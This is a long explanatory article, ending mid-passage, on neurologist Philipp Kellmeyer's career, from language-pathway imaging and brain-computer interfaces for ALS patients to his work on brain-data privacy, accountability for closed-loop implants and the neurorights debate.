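# Philipp Kellmeyer: from neurology in Freiburg to responsible AI in Mannheim

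## Medical training and brain research in Freiburg

Philipp Kellmeyer is a German neurologist and neuroscientist who works on the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI) and of neurotechnology, devices that record or alter nervous system activity. He came to this work from brain research at the University Medical Center Freiburg, where he used imaging to study language in the brain and worked on systems to let paralysed people communicate. Much of his later writing is on neuroethics, the study of the ethical, legal and social questions that brain research and brain devices raise.

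| Years | Post |
|---|---|
| From 2017 | Affiliated researcher, Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine, University of Zurich |
| 2018–2021 | Research fellow, Freiburg Institute for Advanced Studies (FRIAS), "Responsible Artificial Intelligence" group |
| From November 2019 | Head of the Human-Technology Interaction Lab, University Medical Center Freiburg (until 2022 the Neuroethics and AI Ethics Lab) |
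| From November 2020 | Member of the board of directors, International Neuroethics Society |
| From September 2023 | Junior professor for Responsible AI and Digital Health, University of Mannheim |

The dates come from two staff pages, the University of Mannheim's *Jun.-Prof. Dr. Philipp Kellmeyer, M.Phil* and the University of Freiburg's *Prof. Dr. Philipp Kellmeyer*. The two pages differ on when the FRIAS fellowship began. FRIAS's *Dr. med. Philipp Kellmeyer* gives the dates as March 2019 to December 2021, but a speaker biography from the 2018 re:publica conference, *Philipp Kellmeyer*, already lists a fellowship for 2018–19, so he probably served two terms in a row.

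Kellmeyer studied medicine in Heidelberg and Zurich. He also took an M.Phil. in experimental psychology at Cambridge, on a full scholarship according to the biography printed with Kellmeyer (2019), *Artificial Intelligence in Basic and Clinical Neuroscience*. He is a board-certified neurologist, which in Germany requires specialist training followed by an examination. His biographies give no years for these qualifications. After his studies, he was a postdoctoral researcher in Freiburg's intracranial EEG and brain imaging group, according to an undated Neuronline biography, *Phillipp Kellmeyer, MD, MPhil*.

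### Two routes for language

His research repeatedly uses three ways of measuring the brain. Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltage changes through electrodes, usually on the scalp. It tracks brain activity by the millisecond but locates it only roughly, because the skull blurs the signal. Intracranial EEG avoids this blurring but requires surgery to place the electrodes inside the skull. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) detects changes in blood oxygen. Because fresh blood flows to active brain tissue, fMRI can show to within a few millimetres which regions were more active during a task, though with a delay of several seconds. Diffusion MRI measures how water moves in the tissue. Water moves more easily along bundles of nerve fibres than across them, so a computer can use these measurements to estimate the paths of the bundles that connect brain regions.

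Kellmeyer's early papers combine the last two methods to study how the brain's language areas connect. He was fifth of fourteen authors on *Ventral and dorsal pathways for language* (2008), in which Saur, Kreher and colleagues tested a model borrowed from vision research. According to the model, speech sounds take two routes through the brain. An upper (dorsal) route turns sound into the mouth movements needed to repeat it, and a lower (ventral) route connects sound with meaning. The results supported this division. Neurologists had traditionally considered the dorsal route the main language pathway, but Saur and colleagues concluded that it mostly maps sound to articulation, while understanding depends on the ventral route between the temporal and frontal lobes.

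Kellmeyer led the 2013 study *Fronto-parietal dorsal and ventral pathways in the context of different linguistic manipulations* (Kellmeyer, Ziegler and colleagues), which followed up an fMRI experiment in which people had altered spoken material in their heads. Some tasks were segmental, involving single speech sounds, and others were suprasegmental, involving features such as stress and melody that stretch over several sounds. Each kind of task had activated a region of the left parietal lobe and a region of the left frontal lobe. To find out how the paired regions connect, Kellmeyer and colleagues took diffusion images of 20 volunteers and used probabilistic fibre tracking, which computes many possible paths from a starting point and keeps the most likely.

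The two kinds of task relied on different connections. For the suprasegmental tasks, the connection ran dorsally, through the arcuate fascicle and a neighbouring bundle, to the pars opercularis, the rear part of the frontal speech region. For the segmental tasks, it ran ventrally, through the extreme capsule, to the pars triangularis just in front. Kellmeyer and colleagues interpreted the dorsal path as a link between memory for speech sounds and the network that controls articulation, which agrees with the 2008 result. The ventral finding fits less well, since processing single sounds does not obviously involve meaning. They suggested that the ventral path "could facilitate" adjusting sounds in the light of word meaning. Their caution is appropriate because fibre tracking only estimates where a pathway probably lies, and they had to infer its function from the tasks in the earlier experiment.

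### Brain-computer interfaces and the ALS brain

By the late 2010s, Kellmeyer had moved from mapping the brain to using its signals. A brain-computer interface (BCI) records brain activity, identifies the patterns that accompany a particular intention, and turns them into a command for a speller, a cursor or a robot. In 2019, Kellmeyer outlined an implanted version, in which electrodes inside the skull detect the brain's electrical activity and send the data to a computer. In his design, a deep-learning program (a many-layered network that learns patterns from examples) analyses the data on a fast graphics processor, and the output drives a screen through which a paralysed person can communicate.

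People with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) are among those with the most to gain. The disease destroys the nerve cells that control movement, and in its late stages can leave a person conscious but "locked in", with almost no way to speak or signal. In the completely locked-in state, the person can no longer move even their eyes.

The disease that makes a patient need a BCI may also degrade the signal the BCI relies on. Many systems detect how the rhythms of the motor cortex change when the user imagines moving a hand, but ALS damages the motor cortex. A designer could use signals from other regions, but only after checking that the disease has spared them. Software tuned on healthy volunteers may also fail in a brain whose rhythms have changed. *Electrophysiological correlates of neurodegeneration in motor and non-motor brain regions* (Kellmeyer, Grosse-Wentrup and colleagues, 2018),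 published in the *Journal of Neural Engineering*, addresses this problem by reviewing other groups' recordings for BCI designers, and reports no new data. Kellmeyer is first author, with four co-authors from Freiburg and Tübingen.

One of his co-authors, Moritz Grosse-Wentrup, had worked on the experimental side. In a study from his group, *Brain-Computer Interfacing in Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis*, Jayaram, Widmann and colleagues (2015) recorded resting EEG from six people with ALS and 32 healthy people. They suspected that EEG-based BCIs had not worked for completely locked-in patients partly because researchers did not know how ALS alters the brain's electrical field. Six patients is a small sample for a disease that varies so much from person to person. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems likewise writes on its page *brain computer interface* that late-stage patients could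 not operate the existing systems, arguably because those systems relied on brain processes that the disease impairs.

Later reviews give a more hopeful picture for patients who still have some movement. *Multimodal Assessment of Consciousness with Brain-Computer Interfaces and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers spellers that use the P300, a voltage change in the brain about 300 milliseconds after an event the user is waiting for. The letters on a screen flash in turn, and the computer selects the one whose flash drew the response. A sizeable share of severely disabled people with ALS could control such a system well enough to communicate. In one analysis, people with severe ALS did about as well as others of their age, even though their brain responses had a different shape. Implants can also decode attempted speech. According to *Advancements in the application of brain-computer interfaces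 based on different paradigms*, a review from December 2025, trying to speak still produces distinct activity in the speech areas of people with ALS, and AI can turn it into synthetic speech close to the patient's former voice. Changes in the ALS brain therefore affect which signal a designer should use but do not rule out a working BCI, and the worry is most serious for patients who are completely locked in.

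Kellmeyer meant to test a device of this kind himself. The Neuronline biography lists among his current projects the preparation of a clinical trial of a wireless BCI to restore communication in severely paralysed patients. A wireless implant avoids a cable through the skin, which poses a lasting infection risk and ties the user to a machine. It is doubtful that the trial ever took place. Both re:publica in 2018 and the biography in Kellmeyer's article of November 2019 describe him as working on a BCI for such patients, but neither mentions a trial under way, and there is no sign of a first patient or a published result. Trials often stop before anything is published, so the lack of results does not prove that none began. But his publications on BCIs that can be traced are reviews and ethical analyses, and none reports a patient using a device he had tested.

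### BrainLinks-BrainTools

In Freiburg, this work took place within BrainLinks-BrainTools, a research cluster that joined engineers, computer scientists, biologists and physicians. The German Research Foundation (DFG) funded it from 2012 to 2019 under Germany's Excellence Initiative, a programme of large competitive grants to universities. The DFG's project record *EXC 1086* describes two technical aims. The first, "Limbs with Neural Control", covered systems that users steer with brain signals, such as prostheses, communication aids and devices for stroke rehabilitation. The second, "Smart Energy-Autonomous Micronodes", covered small implants with their own power supply that would detect disturbances such as epileptic seizures and counteract them. Such closed-loop devices measure brain activity and adjust their own action in response.

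The first aim relied on shared control. BrainLinks-BrainTools' *Clinical Application of LiNC for the Control of External Devices* explains that the user's brain signal supplies a high-level goal and the prosthesis works out the rest by its own intelligence. The user doesn't have to steer every joint by thought, but the machine makes some of the decisions.

The DFG's summary of the cluster's results lists discussion of the ethical aspects of research and technology among the cluster's goals, and reports more than 800 publications. Members came from the Faculty of Philosophy as well as from engineering, biology and the medical centre, according to BrainLinks-BrainTools' *Interdisciplinary Neurotechnological Research*. When DFG funding ended in 2019, the state of Baden-Württemberg took over the funding, and BrainLinks-BrainTools is now a permanent research centre of the university with its own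 building.

Kellmeyer's biographies describe him as a scientific member of the cluster, but he was not one of its leaders. The DFG record lists the roboticist Wolfram Burgard as spokesperson and 24 participating researchers. Kellmeyer is not among them, but several of his co-authors are, including Tonio Ball and Andreas Schulze-Bonhage from the ALS review and Cornelius Weiller from the language studies.

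Kellmeyer wrote about the cluster's BCI decoders and robots as a clinician who saw them up close, but he did not build them. Robin Schirrmeister, Ball, Burgard and six others wrote the 2017 paper that applied convolutional neural networks, a type of deep learning first successful with images, to decoding EEG. Kellmeyer was not a co-author. In his 2019 article, he cites Schirrmeister and colleagues for that work and for software that sorts EEG recordings into normal and pathological, and he credits Felix Burget and colleagues with controlling an autonomous robot through a BCI. The DFG's selection of the cluster's publications does include a 2017 commentary with his name on it, about ethical priorities for neurotechnology and AI.

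### The crisis in neuroimaging

In September 2017 Kellmeyer published *Ethical and Legal Implications of the Methodological Crisis in Neuroimaging* in the *Cambridge Quarterly of Healthcare Ethics*. The article raises ethical questions about the kind of research in which he had trained. The crisis concerns findings that other researchers cannot reproduce, and the article examines the effects unreliable brain science could have outside the laboratory.

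The first work he cites is a 2016 paper by Anders Eklund, Thomas Nichols and Hans Knutsson on false positives in fMRI. An fMRI analysis divides the brain into tens of thousands of small cubes and tests each for activity. With 50,000 cubes and the usual 5 per cent threshold, about 2,500 would look active by chance. Researchers therefore often count only clusters of neighbouring cubes that are too large to be likely by chance. Eklund and colleagues found that this method produced far more false positives than it should. Newspapers and magazines wrote of a software bug that put 15 years of research in doubt. Kellmeyer also cites the calmer replies, including one co-written by Nichols.

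Other faults on his list stem more from researchers' habits than from software. Studies with small samples miss many real effects and exaggerate the ones they find. In "double dipping", researchers choose a brain region because it shows an effect and then measure the effect in the same data, which inflates the measured effect. Some researchers form their hypothesis after seeing the results and present it as a prediction. Published papers often describe their methods in too little detail for anyone to repeat the analysis, and positive findings are more likely to be published. Results can also depend on the choice of program. In one study he cites, two standard packages gave different results on the brains of people with ALS and dementia.

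Kellmeyer's criticism extended to his own field. His references include critiques of diffusion MRI, the method used in his 2013 paper. They also include a study on which he was third author, about language pathways in acute aphasia (the sudden loss of language, typically after a stroke).

In the article, Kellmeyer asks whether faulty models of how the brain produces thought and behaviour could put patients at risk when physicians apply them to neurological or psychiatric illness, and whether researchers therefore have special obligations. He cites four histories of lobotomy, the operation in which surgeons cut connections in the frontal lobes of psychiatric patients. He also cites more recent work that uses machine learning on brain scans to predict Alzheimer's disease or to tell Parkinson's disease from a similar disorder. The danger is real but indirect, because a false finding in a basic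 fMRI study harms a patient only if it also passes the clinical testing that ought to precede a new diagnosis or treatment. A diagnostic program can also be accurate even where the theory of the brain behind it is wrong. The argument is strongest where clinical testing is weak, as it was for lobotomy.

In the legal part, Kellmeyer surveys how American courts have used brain images as evidence and considers what trouble the methodological problems may cause in criminal justice. He cites the Daubert standard, which US federal judges use to decide whether expert evidence is reliable enough to hear. Judges may consider a method's known error rate, and an expert who relies on fMRI can hardly state one if the field has been miscalculating its false positives. The damage a bad scan does in court also depends on whether it sways anyone, and the experiments he cites had conflicting results. In some,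 neuroscientific language or a picture of a brain made a weak argument more convincing, but in a 2011 study of mock criminal trials, brain images had no effect on the verdict.

The article closes with remedies from within the field, including common standards for analysis and public archives such as OpenfMRI, where other researchers can download the original scans and check a result. Open archives can also put privacy at risk, and here Kellmeyer cites a survey of de-anonymisation, the techniques for identifying people in anonymised records.

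## The 2018 paper on brain data and the work that led to it

Anyone who builds a brain-computer interface (BCI) for paralysed patients must settle how much the software may decide for the user and what happens to the brain recordings. Kellmeyer was working on a BCI in Freiburg when he wrote about the software's decisions in 2016 and about the recordings in 2018.

### The accountability gap

In *The Effects of Closed-Loop Medical Devices*, Kellmeyer, Cochrane and colleagues (2016) examined how these devices affect patients' autonomy and who is accountable when one fails. Their main example is an implant for people whose epilepsy drugs do not control. Electrodes record brain activity, a computer checks the recordings for signs of an approaching seizure, and the implant stimulates the brain electrically to prevent or interrupt the seizure.

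Responsibility for a mistake depends partly on how the program works. An engineer can write fixed rules, so that a certain pattern always triggers a certain pulse, and whoever wrote a bad rule is then to blame for it. But if the engineer uses a machine-learning program that sets the timing and strength of stimulation by adapting to the patient's recordings, the engineer can't predict exactly what the implant will do.

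Responsibility also depends on what the patient knows. In *Mind the accountability gap*, a guest post on an Oxford University blog, Kellmeyer (2016) described two settings for such an implant. It can work silently, or it can show the patient her current risk as a traffic light, so that she can climb down from a ladder or get off her bicycle when it turns red. The light gives her more control, but she is partly to blame if she ignores it and causes an accident. With the silent setting, no one can reasonably blame her for a particular seizure, even though she agreed to have the implant.

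The gap in accountability appears when an adaptive program runs without alerting the patient. If the implant misses a seizure and someone gets hurt, the patient had no warning, the programmer never chose the response that failed, the company sold an approved device, and the regulator approved a program that has since changed. Kellmeyer and colleagues asked whether so many parties then share responsibility that nobody can hold any one of them accountable.

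They compared the implant with the implantable defibrillator, a device already in use that shocks the heart when it detects a dangerous rhythm. In observational studies, up to 13 per cent of patients received unnecessary shocks because the algorithm had misclassified their heartbeat. The comparison illustrates well how a device can act without the patient having a say, but it fits machine learning poorly because defibrillators at the time generally followed programmed criteria. It also suggests that liability can be unclear even when no AI is involved.

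Kellmeyer and colleagues also considered the objection that the engineer decides how much freedom to give the program, and so remains responsible for whatever it does. They thought this made no difference to their thesis, but it makes the gap in responsibility narrower than they suggest. Where manufacturers must pay for harm from a defective product even if they were not careless, an injured patient has someone to sue. Some of the gap remains, because she may struggle to prove that an unpredictable program was defective, and it may still be unclear who deserves moral blame.

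They judged that the benefits outweighed the risks for paralysed patients. A BCI speller lets a locked-in person take part in decisions about her own care, and a fault usually causes only a spelling error. Because a learning program may choose some of the letters, they suggested that the patient should have the final say over the text. They also wanted future trials to include interviews with patients, since researchers knew little about how such implants affect a person's sense of control. They proposed an international task force that would include patients and members of the public.

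Other researchers took the discussion further. *Closed-Loop Medical Devices Might Reduce Iatrogenic Loss of Autonomous Action Selection* (2017) raised the possibility that these devices could reduce the loss of autonomy caused by treatment. Ligthart, Kooijmans and colleagues later applied the questions of autonomy and accountability to criminal justice in *Closed-Loop Brain Devices in Offender Rehabilitation*.

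### Four priorities in *Nature*

In May 2017, a group of neuroscientists, clinicians, ethicists and AI engineers met at Columbia University in New York to discuss the ethics of neurotechnology and AI. *Nature* published their recommendations that November as *Four Ethical Priorities for Neurotechnologies and AI*, by Yuste, Goering and colleagues (2017). Kellmeyer was one of 25 authors, as were Joseph Fins and Christine Mitchell, who had worked with him on the closed-loop paper. The priorities were:

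- Privacy and consent: nobody should share a person's neural data unless that person has explicitly agreed, and governments should strictly regulate its sale.
- Agency and identity: international law should protect people's ability to choose their own actions. The authors cite a man who, after seven years with a brain stimulator for depression, had begun to wonder whether his behaviour came from the device, the illness or himself.
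- Augmentation: guidelines should set limits on devices that enhance mental or physical abilities, with strict rules for military use.
- Bias: developers should routinely counter bias in machine learning, and should give likely users, especially marginalised ones, a say in the design.

With so many authors, it is impossible to tell what Kellmeyer contributed. But he returned to the proposals on consent and data processing in more detail in the paper he wrote alone the following year. His affiliation with the Zurich bioethics institute also dates from 2017. Nikola Biller-Andorno, the last author of the closed-loop paper, works there.

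### *Big Brain Data*

*Neuroethics* published *Big Brain Data* online in May 2018. In it, Kellmeyer (2018) predicted that wearable EEG devices, large databases and machine learning would together lead to large-scale collection of brain data. He welcomed much of this, since it could improve diagnosis and make brain-computer interfaces work better. He worried mainly that companies would collect data from vulnerable people without control and trade it without regulation.

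Kellmeyer's central example is a locked-in woman who uses a BCI speller to talk with nurses, doctors, friends and her husband. She might not mind if someone read her request to adjust the bed, but she might well object if anyone read a conversation with her husband about her fear of death. He asks whether the speller should save such conversations at all, delete them after a set time, or keep them behind a password that only she can use.

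Later the woman can no longer use the speller, and she develops pneumonia that requires ventilation in an induced coma. Her husband, now her legal representative, says she would want no further treatment. Her doctor remembers that a few weeks earlier she used the speller to say she wanted full treatment in any emergency. Kellmeyer leaves open whether a judge may demand the log files if the case goes to court.

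There is a strong case for letting the judge see the logs, because the woman's life is at stake and they may be the best evidence of what she wanted. But people who can speak usually leave no transcript of their private conversations. If courts can read the logs, she cannot confide in anyone without creating evidence. A court could reduce the intrusion by appointing someone to search only for statements about treatment. It would also have to ask whether the words were hers, because a program that predicts letters may have supplied some of them. Kellmeyer and colleagues had wanted patients to have the final say in 2016, which would help here by showing which messages she had approved. *Ethics of brain-computer interface in mental healthcare* also lists testimony and consent to treatment among the legal issues that decoded speech raises.

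The log contains only what the woman chose to say, so a judge could treat it much like letters or emails. The brain recordings behind it are a harder case. Kellmeyer warned that the recordings and the text together would make her easy to identify.

Research participants also risk being re-identified. Brain activity has individual features, a little like a fingerprint, so removing a name from a recording may not make it anonymous. Someone who identified the participant could threaten to reveal a brain disease. Hackers could also attack the devices. Kellmeyer cited no actual attack on a BCI, but researchers had already broken into a wireless defibrillator with equipment from an ordinary electronics shop, and he thought BCIs were probably just as vulnerable. A criminal could disable a patient's speller until she paid a ransom, or take control of a robotic prosthesis.

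Machine learning creates other risks. A program trained to recognise skin cancer mostly from pictures of light-skinned people may perform worse on dark skin. And because these methods work best with plentiful data, researchers may move to fields that have it, taking money and staff away from rare diseases and from countries with little digital infrastructure. Kellmeyer described this shift as a possibility that funding agencies could still prevent.

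He also applied the closed-loop problem to consumer products, imagining an EEG headset that changes a person's social media feed according to her brain activity. As she and the algorithm adapt to each other, she may lose track of which preferences were originally hers. Recommendations in online shops already have a milder effect of this kind.

### Remedies

Kellmeyer wanted legislators to require encryption and hardware protection on the device. He wanted data in transit to be encrypted end to end, so that only the sender and recipient could read them. He also asked for audit trails, which record what happens to the data.

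Kellmeyer recommended federated learning to keep brain data off company servers. In federated learning, each device trains a copy of a program on its owner's data and sends the server only the resulting changes to the program's numerical settings, whereas companies ordinarily gather the data in one place and train the program there. The server combines the changes from many devices to improve the program for everyone. These changes can still reveal something about the data, so engineers may add differential privacy, a method that mixes in enough random noise that no single person's data make much difference. Kellmeyer also mentioned this method, but he mistakenly grouped it with blockchain as a way of tracking data.

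He suggested that companies should have to ask users before transferring any brain data, instead of leaving them to find out how to refuse. The terms should be clear and let people agree to one use but not another. Users should also have a right to know when they are dealing with an intelligent system, who trained it and on what data. He thought clear terms would not be enough without "data literacy", a basic public understanding of what big data and machine learning can and cannot do.

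These measures protect people better against thieves than against companies, because encryption doesn't restrain a firm that the user has allowed to read the data. Consent is also weaker than it looks, partly because, as Kellmeyer himself notes, people accept poor privacy terms for fear of social exclusion if they don't use a service. Yuste and colleagues had also pointed out that data from people who share willingly, combined with other records, may allow "good enough" conclusions about people who refuse. Only rules on how companies may use the data can prevent this. Kellmeyer came closest to such rules when he proposed that democratic institutions classify biomedical data by the risk of misuse.

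He was doubtful about commercial "data banks", firms that would specialise in data security and act as intermediaries between users and those who want their data. He thought the idea deserved investigation but might speed up the privatisation and trading of health data. His doubt is reasonable, because a firm that earns money by granting access has a motive to grant more.

### Are brain data special?

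In 2018 Kellmeyer left open whether the law should treat brain data as a separate class. He noted that researchers had inferred suicide risk from Facebook posts, and asked whether casual posts might therefore count as biomedical data. The *Nature* comment gives similar examples. Typing patterns could help doctors diagnose Parkinson's disease earlier, and the movements of a person's phone could point to the first signs of Alzheimer's.

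Three years later, he and his coauthors took the position in *Towards a Governance Framework for Brain Data* (Ienca, Fins et al., 2021) that brain data carry distinctive risks. Kellmeyer was one of three corresponding authors. Brain signals are the most direct correlates of mental states, and people mostly cannot control which signals they give off. Recordings may also capture inner speech and intentions that a person never acts on. Someone whose every movement is watched can still keep her thoughts private, but perhaps not if the observer also has her brain data. Some devices can also alter brain activity, not just record it.

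Susser and Cabrera (2023) rejected most of this reasoning in *Brain Data in Context*. They argue that brain data raise serious privacy concerns, but for now the same ones as genetic data and online tracking. A brain signal means little until someone links it to behaviour or other measurements. Much behaviour is habitual, so people have little control over what it reveals. Because phones are far more common than BCIs, behaviour is also harder to hide in practice than brain activity. They cite leaked Facebook documents about tools that could infer when teenagers felt "anxious" or "overwhelmed". They also argue that no one can foresee what analysts will one day infer from personal data of any kind.

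Susser and Cabrera instead use the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of "contextual integrity", which holds that privacy depends on whether information flows in a way that suits its setting. On this view, the speller log is a problem because words meant for a husband reach a company or a court, and it matters little that they came from a brain. Susser and Cabrera fear that a campaign for special brain rights could weaken efforts to pass better privacy law for everyone. Sara Goering, a lead author of the *Nature* comment, and several co-authors replied in *Privacy Protections in and across Contexts* (2024) that contextual integrity is not enough.

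Kellmeyer's closest reply to this criticism predates it. Ienca and colleagues had already granted that behavioural data can reveal mental states and that many consumer devices are imprecise, but they expected brain data to reveal more as methods improved. In *'Neurorights'*, a 2022 chapter, Kellmeyer described the mental realm as "exceptionally hard (if not impossible)" to access from outside. He also admitted that giving it special protection presupposes a precise account of how experience relates to brain processes, which neuroscience cannot yet provide. That admission supports his critics' case about present devices. But their comparison with online tracking does not address implants that stimulate the brain, which browsing records cannot do.

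Regulators have tended to stress what makes neurodata distinctive. In *Why neurotechnology and neurodata*, the UK's data protection authority, the ICO, lists people's lack of direct control over what they disclose among three specific risks. In *Neurodata, personal data like no other*, written for the ICO's French counterpart, Chatellier (2025) called neurodata "unlike any other" personal data, although the EU's list of sensitive data does not name them. *Beyond neural data* offers a middle way between the two camps by applying the term "cognitive biometrics" to all data from which a device can infer mental states, including data from fitness trackers and virtual-reality headsets.

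### What decoding can do now

Kellmeyer's 2018 account of machine learning is now out of date. His examples were a program that played Go and networks that sorted medical images, and he wrote that most programs had difficulty applying what they had learned to a new kind of problem. Large language models have since made such transfer much easier, and researchers now use them in brain decoding. *Neurorights versus externalism about mental content* (2025) discusses combining fMRI with language models to turn brain signals into text.

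A company could not easily use either this method or a speech implant to read a stranger's thoughts. An fMRI scan requires a person to lie still in a large machine, and the implant requires brain surgery and works only from the user's attempts to speak. Consumer devices reveal much less. By 2024, products on sale included meditation apps, games and attention-tracking headphones, according to the news outlet Context. *Mind Your Mind* (2026), a guide from the European neuroscience organisation EBRAINS, explains that neurodata reflect thoughts and feelings only "crudely". Susser and Cabrera are therefore right about the headsets people can buy today, but the case for special protection is strongest for implants.

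Even a crude recording needs protection, because it may help to identify the person recorded or show signs of illness. EBRAINS found that many consumer products do not yet fully follow the ethical guidelines, partly because the rules are unclear. In Mindwise's *Brain Data Leak Out*, a neurofeedback researcher describes an actual leak of the kind Kellmeyer warned about. The data came from a consumer EEG headband similar to the devices used in the researcher's own studies but sold with far less oversight.

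## The Responsible AI group at FRIAS and the debate on neurorights

Kellmeyer's 2018 proposals left open whether existing rights protect people's brains and minds from misuse of neurotechnology, or whether people need new ones, which many authors call "neurorights". He took up this legal question at the Freiburg Institute for Advanced Studies (FRIAS), the University of Freiburg's institute for fellowships and interdisciplinary research groups.

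FRIAS ran a research focus on responsible AI in the academic year 2018/19. FRIAS's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* lists four organisers: the roboticist Wolfram Burgard, the philosopher Oliver Müller, the international lawyer Silja Vöneky (Voeneky in her English publications) and the neurologist Kellmeyer. The research focus led to a group of the same name in the university's Saltus programme, which supports interdisciplinary projects. These two stages probably explain the different dates given for Kellmeyer's fellowship. The University of Freiburg's *Neuroethics & AI-Ethics* lists him as a senior fellow in the research focus for 2018/19, so the later starting dates would refer only to the Saltus group.

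The organisers planned to study machines that learn and act on their own, from medical devices to self-driving cars. They wanted to examine whether national laws, treaties and voluntary codes of conduct were adequate for such machines, and how courts could decide who is liable for harm. They also planned to look at safeguards in software and hardware, and at how these machines affect philosophical ideas of agency and action. Kellmeyer and Müller had already raised the liability question for brain implants in their 2016 paper on closed-loop devices.

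The four also edited *The Cambridge Handbook of Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which has 28 chapters and is free to read. Its eight parts cover the foundations of responsible AI, governance, liability, discrimination, data, companies, healthcare and neurotechnology, and security and war. About half the chapters deal mainly with law. Among the others, Jaan Tallinn and Richard Ngo write about automating the supervision of AI systems that act for people, and Catrin Misselhorn about whether machines can be moral agents. Burgard introduces the technology, Vöneky and Thorsten Schmidt propose a way to regulate high-risk products, and Müller and Boris Essmann write about AI-supported BCIs.

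Some parts of the handbook are more dated than others. It came out in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT, and no chapter title mentions language models. Thomas Burri's chapter on the EU's AI regulation discusses a draft that the EU changed considerably before adopting it in 2024. Kellmeyer's chapter, *'Neurorights'*, depends less on the state of AI because it is mostly about what the law should protect and how.

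### Mental privacy and mental integrity

Researchers had no agreed definition of mental privacy, so Kellmeyer proposed a working one. He describes it as "the domain of a person's active brain processes and experiences", such as perceptions, thoughts and emotions, which outsiders can hardly access, if at all. This definition is awkward to use in law. Electrodes can already record active brain processes, even if they reveal little about experience. And if thoughts count as private because outsiders can't reach them, the private domain shrinks as decoding improves, which is when people most need protection.

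Kellmeyer avoids this problem by defining informational privacy as a person's autonomy over how others collect, access and use data and information about her. A company can therefore violate her privacy even if her data are easy to read and she does not own them. He cites *McInerney v MacDonald*, a 1992 case in which Canada's Supreme Court held that a doctor owned the medical records but had to let the patient see them. The person described by the data has a legitimate interest in preventing their misuse, whoever owns them. He also warns that when several parties create, store and use the data, perhaps in different countries, it may be unclear who is responsible for looking after them.

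Kellmeyer thinks the law may be able to protect experience even though neuroscience can't yet explain how the brain produces it, because courts already deal with inner states. They punish perjury and hate speech, although no one can observe the offender's mind. This is a good argument, since a judge doesn't need a theory of consciousness to infer from outward evidence that a witness lied.

Kellmeyer describes mental integrity as the intactness of a person's brain and of the accompanying mental experience. Someone who sees a red apple on a table normally experiences its shape and colour together, but psychosis or drugs can break that unity. Anyone who interferes with mental integrity needs a reasonable justification, such as treating psychosis with medication.

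Neurotechnology is only one possible source of harm. Kellmeyer points out that psychotherapy and meditation can have serious adverse effects, and he worries about apps designed to exploit the brain's reward mechanisms to keep people engaged. By contrast, he saw no evidence that common forms of brain stimulation from outside the skull have serious adverse effects. This understates the risk, because magnetic stimulation can, in rare cases, trigger a seizure. His wider point still makes it hard to justify a right aimed at neurotechnology alone. But a right against everything that can disturb a person's mind would cover much of ordinary life, so lawmakers would still have to decide which interference is wrongful.

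He calls mental privacy and mental integrity "anthropological goods", meaning basic aspects of human existence in which people have had a strong interest throughout history and across cultures, as they have in food, shelter and freedom. Such goods come before any ethical or legal claim and often provide the basis for one. He compares them to the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's "capabilities", the things people must be able to do and be to live well.

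Neuroscientists, philosophers and lawyers can agree on the term before they argue about rights, but it does little to resolve that argument. Everyone can agree that food is a basic good and still disagree about whether the state must provide it. Kellmeyer also assumes that people everywhere have valued mental privacy, without citing historical or cross-cultural evidence.

### Conservatives and reformers

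Kellmeyer divides the debate on neurorights into two main camps and adds a position of his own. He counts the legal scholars Sjors Ligthart and Christoph Bublitz among the conservatives, who think existing fundamental rights already cover mental privacy and mental integrity. Reformers want new rights or changes to existing ones. His examples are a 2017 paper by Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno, which proposed rights to cognitive liberty, mental privacy, mental integrity and psychological continuity, and the *Nature* comment of the same year. Kellmeyer co-wrote the comment but had moved away from its position by 2022.

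The reformers' case is strongest where existing rights are unclear. The people who wrote the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948 could not have foreseen devices that record brain activity and infer mental states from it. Freedom of thought is an absolute right, so a state may never restrict it, even to fight crime, whereas privacy is a qualified right that a state may limit for a good enough reason. If police one day used a brain scan to look for a suspect's memory of a crime, the outcome could depend on which right a court applied. Courts might take years to settle this, and they usually rule only after someone has suffered harm. A new right could settle it in advance. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, set a precedent in genetics when it adopted a declaration on human genetic data in 2003.

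Kellmeyer objects that new rights can have unintended consequences. Rights often conflict, and each new one makes it harder to balance them. An absolute right to mental privacy, for example, might prevent a court from reading the speller log of a locked-in patient even to find out whether she wanted to live. But existing rights conflict too, and a carefully written new right could reduce uncertainty by specifying which interest comes first. The objection therefore applies more to vague or absolute rights than to new rights in general.

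He also reports the criticism known as rights inflation, which holds that turning more and more ethical demands into fundamental rights makes it harder for a society to deal with structural injustice. Kellmeyer presents this as a common criticism and cites a reply to it, so he does not seem to rely on it. The criticism is also weaker here than in some other debates, since the reformers propose only a handful of rights and most of them overlap with existing ones.

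Kellmeyer thinks existing fundamental rights are a sufficient foundation, but people can't easily use them. The relevant rules are scattered across countries and areas of law. He wants legislators to connect the fundamental rights to specific laws, for example on consumer protection, so that a person can go to court and win. Ethical codes and international declarations would support these laws.

Kellmeyer calls this an intermediate position, but he agrees with the conservatives on whether new human rights are needed. By his own account, conservatives must show how existing law could protect people's minds in particular situations, and he sets himself a similar task. A conservative about human rights can also consistently support a new consumer law. Kellmeyer adds an emphasis on enforcement, and he is willing to use the word "neurorights" for the old rights and new applied laws together. He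 acknowledges that he is not a legal scholar and offers an outside view of the legal debate.

### What the applied laws would have to do

The chapter says little about what these laws should contain. More detail is available in the governance framework for brain data that Kellmeyer and Vöneky wrote with Ienca and colleagues. It has four areas:

- Binding regulation: data-protection law should treat brain data as a special category, and labour law could prevent employers from using them to monitor productivity.
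- Ethics and soft law: companies should ask users to opt in, and explain what they can infer from the data, how accurately, and who will have access.
- Responsible innovation: developers should test their products properly, collect no more data than they need and stop making health claims without evidence.
- Human rights: governments should decide whether to add clauses to treaties, adopt a new declaration or reinterpret existing rights.

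An ordinary consumer product shows where the gaps are. Suppose a company sells a woman in Germany an EEG headband with an app that gives her a daily "focus score". It markets the headband for wellness and stores her recordings on its servers.

Because the company makes no medical claims, it avoids most of the EU's rules on medical devices. Those rules cover some brain stimulators sold for non-medical purposes, but not a headband that only records. Consumer law lets her challenge misleading advertising and unfair contract terms. This helps her if the focus score is worthless, but less if the score is accurate and she objects to how the company uses it.

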